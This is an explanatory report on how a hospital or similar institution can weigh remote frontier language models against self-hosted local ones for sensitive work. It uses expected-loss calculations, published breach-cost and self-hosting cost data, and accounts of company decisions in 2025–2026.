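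Before estimating costs, the hospital should drop every option that a law or contract forbids. If it treated the fine for an illegal disclosure as one more cost, a large enough saving elsewhere could make breaking the law look worthwhile.

| Limit | What it rules out | What could bring the option back |
|---|---|---|
| The work is classified | Ordinary commercial APIs | A cloud that the government has authorised for it |
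| A client's contract forbids outside processing | Remote models, and probably private cloud | The client's written consent |
| The provider has not signed a HIPAA contract | Sending it American patients' records | A signed contract |
| No legal basis for sending European data abroad | Providers that process it elsewhere | Processing in Europe, or approved contract clauses |
| An in-house rule bans Chinese models | Many of the strongest local models | A change to the rule |

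The last column distinguishes real prohibitions from paperwork. A missing contract may take a few weeks to fix. The institution can change its in-house rules, and the comparison may give it a reason to do so.

Poor quality can rule out the local option too. American lawyers owe their clients competent work as well as confidentiality, so a firm can't rely on a local model that often misses the central legal point, even if no files leave the firm.

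### Expected loss

The hospital can compare the remaining options by expected loss, which is what each would cost in an average year:

*N* · *f* · *s* · *c* + *q* · *E* + *K*

- *N* is the number of tasks a year.
- *f* is the share of tasks that fail.
- *s* is the share of failures that nobody notices.
- *c* is the average cost of an unnoticed failure.
- *q* is the probability of an exposure during the year.
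- *E* is the cost of an exposure.
- *K* is the running cost, including the staff time spent redoing failures that someone caught.

The numbers in this example are invented. An institution has 100,000 tasks a year. The remote model fails on 8% of them and the local model on 14%. One failure in five goes unnoticed and costs $400.

| | Remote | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 8,000 | 14,000 |
| Unnoticed failures | 1,600 | 2,800 |
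| Cost of unnoticed failures | $640,000 | $1,120,000 |

The local model's extra errors cost $480,000 a year. If an exposure would cost $20 million, running locally pays only when remote use adds more than

$480,000 ÷ $20,000,000 = 2.4 percentage points

to the yearly probability of an exposure. If local running also costs $120,000 a year more, the break-even rises to 3.0 points.

Both models also make errors that someone catches, and the local model makes 4,800 more of these a year. At 25 minutes each, redoing the work takes 2,000 hours, which at $40 an hour costs another $80,000 and raises the break-even to 3.4 points. The calculations below leave out this cost.

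The break-even applies to the increase in leak probability from remote use, because a local system can leak too. If the local system were more likely to leak, it would be worse than the remote one on both errors and exposure.

### Adding a hybrid scheme

Suppose 30% of the tasks contain sensitive data and the institution runs only those locally. If those tasks are no harder than the rest, the extra errors cost 30% of $480,000, or $144,000. The institution still needs the local machines, so the full $120,000 still applies and the total is $264,000.

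The table adds the expected cost of exposure for three guesses at how much remote use raises the yearly probability of exposure. The last row assumes that the router sends some sensitive tasks to the remote model by mistake and that a resulting breach would cost $5 million.

| | 0.5 points | 2 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything remote | $100,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| Everything local | $600,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
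| Hybrid, perfect routing | $264,000 | $264,000 | $264,000 |
| Hybrid, some routing mistakes | $289,000 | $364,000 | $464,000 |

The hybrid beats running everything locally in every column. It also beats remote use once the added probability passes about 1.3 points, or 1.8 with routing mistakes included. It does less well if the sensitive tasks are harder, as they often are. If the local model trailed by 12 points on those tasks instead of 6, its extra errors would cost $288,000, and even with perfect routing the hybrid would beat remote use only if the added probability were above about 2 points.

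### Which input changes the answer

The next table changes one input at a time and includes the $120,000 for local running.

| Change | Extra yearly cost of running locally | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $600,000 | 3.0 points |
| Local model fails on 10% of tasks | $280,000 | 1.4 points |
| Local model fails on 20% | $1,080,000 | 5.4 points |
| Shares of unnoticed failures from the invented appeals test (25% remote, 39% local) | $1,520,000 | 7.6 points |
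| An unnoticed failure costs $100 | $240,000 | 1.2 points |
| An unnoticed failure costs $4,000 | $4,920,000 | 24.6 points |
| An exposure costs $5 million | $600,000 | 12 points |
| An exposure costs $100 million | $600,000 | 0.6 points |

If the institution believes that remote use adds 0.5 points, the remote model is better in all eight rows, but if it believes the figure is 2 points, the local model is better in three of them. The institution can measure failure rates on a few hundred of its own cases, but it has to guess the added probability, and reasonable guesses could differ by a factor of 100. The answer therefore depends more on that guess than on any other input.

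The next factor is the cost of an unnoticed failure. A lost appeal for an expensive drug could easily cost $4,000, and at that price the weaker local model would be justified only if the remote provider were very likely to leak the data.

When comparing options, a range of estimates is more useful than a single guess. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of using language models in security operations centres, the teams that investigate alerts about possible attacks. It gives each uncertain input a probability distribution and simulates many outcomes. Most set-ups lost money. Accuracy determined which ones were profitable, while the cost of errors and the price of the model mattered less.

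Casoria and colleagues assume that the finished work is always as good as human work, which is why their result seems to contradict the table above, where the cost of an error matters a great deal. Under that assumption, staff spend time checking and redoing faulty work, but no error reaches a customer. Their result suits work in which reviewers catch nearly every error, and the evidence on human review makes that hard to assume for appeals.

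Using a range also helps avoid the common mistake of relying on the middle guess. Suppose the hospital's advisers think the added probability is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10 points. The middle guess of 1 point is well below the break-even of 3.0, so it favors the remote model. But expected loss depends on the average, which is 3.7, so the full range favors the local one.

### What breaches cost

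Public data on security incidents provide a rough check on the two exposure figures. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025), based on more than 150,000 incidents, estimates that a typical organisation has a 9.3% chance of at least one significant incident in a year, with 9.1% in healthcare and 6.8% in finance. An added 3 points from one AI provider would therefore raise a hospital's total yearly risk by a third. That seems high for a provider that deletes text after 30 days, though Cyentia's estimate covers only incidents that became public.

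The cost data vary more. In Cyentia's data, the median incident from 2015 to 2024 cost $603,000, while the mean was $14 million because a few incidents were very large. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives a global average of $4.99 million. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives averages of $11.5 million in the United States, $6.64 million in healthcare and $6.29 million in finance. The table shows how each figure would change the break-even, again with the $120,000 included.

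| Cost of an exposure | Source | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| $0.6 million | Cyentia Institute, median incident | About 100 points |
| $6.64 million | Baker Donelson, healthcare average | 9.0 points |
| $11.5 million | Baker Donelson, American average | 5.2 points |
| $14 million | Cyentia Institute, mean incident | 4.3 points |
| $20 million | The example | 3.0 points |
| $32 million | Cyentia Institute, start of the worst 5% | 1.9 points |

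Expected loss is an average, so the mean is the right figure to use, even though most incidents cost far less. Even the mean gives a higher break-even than the example. A $20 million loss would be extreme for an organisation with revenue between $100 million and $1 billion, because 95% of incidents at such organisations cost $12.3 million or less. Large losses at smaller companies are also rare in insurance data. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), only 66 of 8,936 claims (0.7%) from companies with revenue under $2 billion reached $5 million, compared with 56 of 235 (24%) from larger ones.

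These figures include ransomware, which stops an organisation from working, whereas a breach at an AI provider would mostly expose text. Accidental disclosures and misuse by insiders cost much less, with a median of about $7,000 in 2024. Intrusions into computer systems, which are closer to a theft from a provider, had a median cost of $1.3 million.

The data also leave out most of the harm to the people whose records leak, because they cover what the organisation pays. If each of the 100,000 tasks concerns a different person and the provider stores text for 30 days, a breach would expose about 8,200 people. Valuing the harm to each at $1,000 adds $8.2 million to the American average of $11.5 million, for a total of $19.7 million. The example's $20 million is therefore too high an estimate of the hospital's own costs but reasonable as a total for everyone affected.

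### What self-hosting costs

We can check the $120,000 using the appeal described at the start. Its 40 calls send 1.35 million tokens in total, but only 54,000 of them are new, and providers charge much less for cached text. The table uses mid-2026 prices for Claude Opus 4.8 and assumes that the model writes 300 tokens per call.

| Part of the appeal | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
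| Text sent for the first time | 54,000 | $6.25 | $0.34 |
| Text sent again | 1,296,000 | $0.50 | $0.65 |
| Text the model writes | 12,000 | $25.00 | $0.30 |
| Total | | | $1.29 |

At this rate, 100,000 tasks cost $129,000 a year. Without the caching discount they would cost about $705,000, so ignoring it makes self-hosting look far cheaper relative to the remote model than it is.

For the local option, *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) prices four Nvidia B200 processors at $16 an hour in total. A year of continuous use at that rate costs $140,000. A full-time technician at $120,000 brings the total to $260,000, which is $131,000 more than the remote model. If the hospital could pay for the processors only during 2,000 office hours, and needed half a technician, it would spend $92,000, or $37,000 less than the remote model. The break-even would fall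 between about 2.2 and 3.1 points, depending on the arrangement, so in this example the running cost matters less than the errors.

Peng and colleagues, who work for the electronics manufacturer Pegatron, followed one of its developers for two 28-day periods. The developer used Claude through Anthropic's service in the first period and GLM on Pegatron's own processors in the second.

| | Claude, remote | GLM, own processors |
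|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | $8,785 | $10,752 for processors reserved day and night, $2,560 for a share of them |
| Code changes that were repairs | 45.9% | 74.9% |
| Changes within a run of three or more repairs | 35.0% | 69.8% |
| Median time between changes | 5.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes |

Including labour, the local set-up cost 40.1% less than Claude when the company shared the processors among users and 43.8% more when it reserved them for one developer. The GLM and Claude models were only 5 points apart on the Intelligence Index at the end of the study, but the odds that a change was a repair were 3.6 times as high with GLM as with Claude, after adjusting for the size of the changes.

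The study covers one developer, with no random assignment, and the two periods used different harnesses, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the model. Part of the repair work in the Claude period was maintenance of the company's testing system, which makes Claude's repair rate look worse than it should. Still, the study is unusual in measuring both costs and mistakes in the same real work.

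Older estimates of when self-hosting pays for itself are less useful for agents. Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, compared nine open-weight models with commercial services and estimated break-even times of 0.3 to 69.3 months. They left out staff and maintenance. They also assumed that the model writes two tokens for every one it reads, but agents read far more than they write. Pegatron's developer used 15.3 billion tokens with Claude, and the model wrote only 20 million of them. With Pan and colleagues' mix, Claude Opus 4.8 would cost about $18 per million tokens, but the developer's actual average was $0.57.

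They also assumed that the hardware is busy throughout working hours. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) argues that the cost per token depends mostly on how many requests the machine is handling at once. On average, that number equals the arrival rate times the time each request takes. If 100,000 tasks arrive over 2,000 working hours and each takes ten minutes, about eight are in progress at any moment. A server that can handle 80 at once costs the same at either load, so each token costs about ten times as much as at full load.

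Small installations can be cheap, but they often save little. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports electricity costs of $0.001 to $0.005 per million tokens for a small model on a consumer card. The hardware adds $0.01 to $0.05, ten times as much. A start-up described in *Create Your Own Work Stack* (2026) moved work costing $88 to $117 a month to its own machine, which cost $10 to $30 a month to run. The saving was at most about $107 a month, and the team had to fix network faults and buy a backup power supply.

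Savings from self-hosting are more reliable at a larger scale. *Thomson* (2026) describes an organisation's own system that has handled more than 40 million requests since April 2026. Running GLM-5.2 on that system cost 19.7% less than buying the same model from outside hosts. The comparison does not cover the price or quality of closed models.

### What the calculation leaves out

The extra 1,200 unnoticed errors occur at a steady rate, so the institution can budget for them, whereas an exposure is unlikely in any given year but costs $20 million when it happens. If the added risk is 2.4 percentage points a year, the chance of at least one such exposure in ten years is about 22%. A hospital that could not survive a $20 million loss should pay more than the expected loss to avoid it. According to Cyentia, the worst 5% of incidents cost more than the affected organisation's annual revenue.

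One breach can also expose thousands of records, and a breach through a provider can expose those of many institutions. Each institution makes its own calculation, so none accounts for the chance that hospitals, law firms and banks all lose data on the same day. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition* puts the median cost of extreme incidents involving many organisations at $90 million. In the institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021), insiders or trusted third parties played a part in 34 of the 50 largest such incidents, which accounted for 99% of the losses.

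Breach costs don't grow in proportion to the number of records either. A hybrid that keeps 95% of sensitive tasks away from the provider does not cut the cost of a breach by 95%, because the hospital still has to pay investigators and lawyers. So in the hybrid table, a breach after a few routing mistakes is listed at $5 million instead of a small fraction of $20 million.

A single total also hides that the hospital saves money by using the remote model, while patients, whom nobody asked, bear most of the harm from a leak. Adding $1,000 per patient to the total counts their loss but does not compensate them. A hospital could ask patients before sending their notes to a provider, and use a local model or its own staff to handle the appeals of those who refuse.

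Exposure is also permanent. A hospital that starts with a local model can switch to a remote one later, but returning to a local model doesn't recover notes that have already leaked. This is a reason to wait when better information or a better local model is likely to arrive soon. In the example, waiting four months costs $160,000 in extra errors, plus $40,000 in running costs. Some errors also cause permanent harm, such as joint damage while a patient goes without a drug, so irreversibility does not always favour the local option.

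### How refusing a better model harms clients

In the example, the local model leaves 1,200 more people a year with an unnoticed error, although institutions often treat it as the cautious choice. If remote use adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly probability of a breach, and a breach would expose the records of all 8,200 people held by the provider, then an average of 41 people a year would be exposed. Keeping the work local is then better for clients only if an exposure harms a person at least 29 times as much as an unnoticed error.

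An exposure might easily be that harmful to a patient whose history an employer or violent partner could use against them, but it probably isn't for most people in the file. The ratio also depends on how many records a breach would expose. If the provider kept a whole year of records, 500 people a year would be exposed on average, and an exposure would need to be only 2.4 times as harmful as an error.

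A ban can also fail to keep data in. Staff who find the approved model too weak may paste records into a personal account, which the hospital's contract doesn't cover. Security specialists call this shadow AI. Baker Donelson reports that in IBM's data, the share of incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% in 2025 to 43% in 2026, and that these incidents cost $5.39 million on average. IBM's figures don't show how many of the employees were getting around a ban.

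A serious counterargument in favor of secrecy is that patients who fear their notes will be sent elsewhere may tell their doctor less, and clients may hold back the fact their lawyer most needs. This harm would affect even people whose data never leaks, and neither column of the calculation includes it. None of the breach or cost studies above measures it, so an institution has to judge it from what its own patients or clients say.

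### What institutions chose in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented choices followed Anthropic's decision in June 2026 to store text from its strongest models for 30 days. The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears* reported in September that large companies were demanding new guarantees or cutting back their use. 李's *AI数据隐私担忧升温，英伟达、Palantir等限制Anthropic模型使用* summarizes that report in detail in Chinese.

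| Organisation | What it did |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | Kept Claude Fable for less sensitive work, such as open-source software, and used its own Nemotron models for monitoring its supply chain |
| Palantir | Stopped offering Fable through its platform and demanded ZDR that Anthropic could not revoke |
| Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy with many government clients | Barred Fable from work involving its proprietary cybersecurity software |
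| A large American utility | Dropped a test of Fable on core power systems but kept Anthropic's products for finance and personnel work |
| Northrop Grumman, a defence company | Has long run open models on servers without an internet connection |
| Novo Nordisk, a drug maker | Allows Claude for public and general material but not for proprietary data |

The accounts differ on how firm these steps were. Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) says the companies "could restrict or cease" their use unless they received guarantees. The evidence for Microsoft is thinner. AI寒武纪's *反噬来了，英伟达限制使用 Anthropic 模型* cites The Information in saying that Microsoft had restricted its staff's use of Fable, but gives no reason or date.

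Most of these organisations divided their work by sensitivity and kept using a frontier model for part of it. Their reported reasons concern control over data. None of the accounts mentions a comparison of error rates, though the organisations may have made one privately.

Several of these companies also gain when businesses avoid the AI labs' remote models. Nvidia sells the chips that companies buy to run their own models, Palantir competes with the AI labs to supply businesses, and Microsoft was offering at least one large OpenAI customer a system that runs entirely on private servers, for millions of dollars over several years. Palantir accepted OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra once it had zero data retention (ZDR), so it was objecting to the terms rather than to remote models as such.

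李 also reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company uses some metadata to improve its models. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI says it uses metadata only "to better understand how our services are used", which does not obviously include improving models. Customers who distrust the providers' assurances have some reason to ask for a precise definition.

Banks instead helped Anthropic design its customer-held storage so that they could keep using the stronger model. Anthropic says that healthcare and public-sector organisations also took part. This account comes from the seller, and it doesn't show how many of the participants later used the system for confidential work.

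Hospitals and governments have also run models on their own machines. Hundreds of Chinese hospitals began using DeepSeek's open-weight models in early 2025, many of them on site. In a commentary that year in the medical journal *JAMA*, Zeng, Qin and colleagues asked whether this was "too fast, too soon", partly because on-site use leaves each hospital responsible for its own security. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its closed models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, but few institutions have the bargaining power to get a closed model onto their own machines.

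Sellers of local tools cite cost as a motive at least as often as secrecy. Morgan (2026), in *I'm the cofounder of the world’s largest platform to run open models*, writes that a financial technology company spent 60% of its annual AI budget on a frontier model in three months. It then moved most engineering work to open models, kept frontier models for hard problems, and cut its token costs by 30%. Morgan runs Ollama, which makes software for running open models, and the figures come from its customers. They don't include the cost of any extra mistakes the open models made. Morgan also says that 85% of the Fortune 500 have Ollama installed on some desktops, but that doesn't mean they use it for confidential work.

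### "Sovereign AI"

Governments were the first to use the term "sovereign AI", meaning a country's ability to build and run AI without depending on foreign companies. According to Forlini, companies adopted the term in 2026. For them it means control over the chips, cloud and models they use, which they often get by running open models in their own cloud environment.

Besides secrecy, the term covers independence from suppliers. *Thomson* gives this as a main reason to self-host, because a customer who can't leave has to accept higher prices. An institution with its own model can also keep using it after a provider withdraws a product or changes its terms. The expected-loss example leaves out these benefits, but a hospital that values them could add the yearly cost of an unplanned switch to the remote model's side of the comparison.

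The label can also make an option sound safer than it is. A company that runs an open model on rented machines may call it sovereign, although the cloud company still controls the hardware. On-premises data is breached too. Baker Donelson reports that it was involved in 30% of the breaches in IBM's 2026 data, up from 20% two years earlier. That share depends on how much data organisations keep on-premises, so it doesn't show that on-premises systems are riskier.

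### When to reopen the decision

A decision made this way can go out of date within months. The hospital should record the inputs it used, the break-even point and who is responsible for the decision, so that this person can check any news against the recorded figures.

The most common reason to repeat the comparison is the release of a new open-weight model that fits the hospital's machines. In the example, a local model that failed on 10% of tasks instead of 14% would lower the break-even from 3.0 to 1.4 points. The hospital can wait until a new model's general scores are clearly better, then rerun its test cases on both that model and the remote one, which has probably improved too.

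A change in a provider's terms can alter both the legal position and the probability of exposure. If a provider starts to keep text that it used to discard, the hospital should stop sending records until its lawyers have checked the new terms. Better terms are also a reason to reconsider a provider. For example, a company that rejected Fable over the 30-day rule can do so now that customer-held storage is in public beta, as Pogorelec reported.

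An incident should change the estimated probability of a breach by an amount the hospital can calculate. Suppose the hospital had assumed 0.5% a year, or one breach in 200 provider-years, and then one of the five providers it followed for a year lost customers' text. Adding this evidence to the old gives 2 breaches in 205 provider-years, or about 1% a year, which is nearly double the earlier estimate but still below the break-even of 3.0 points. A leak at the hospital's own provider deserves more weight, because the cause may still be there. Near misses inside the hospital, such as a local agent almost sending notes to the wrong clinic, should also affect the estimate.

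After a new law, court ruling or client contract, the hospital has to check again which options are forbidden. The change may rule out the option in use or allow one that the hospital had dropped. For example, if a regulator approved a new basis for sending health data abroad, a European hospital that had ruled out an American provider on legal grounds would have to compare the errors and exposure of that provider's model with those of the model in use for the first time.
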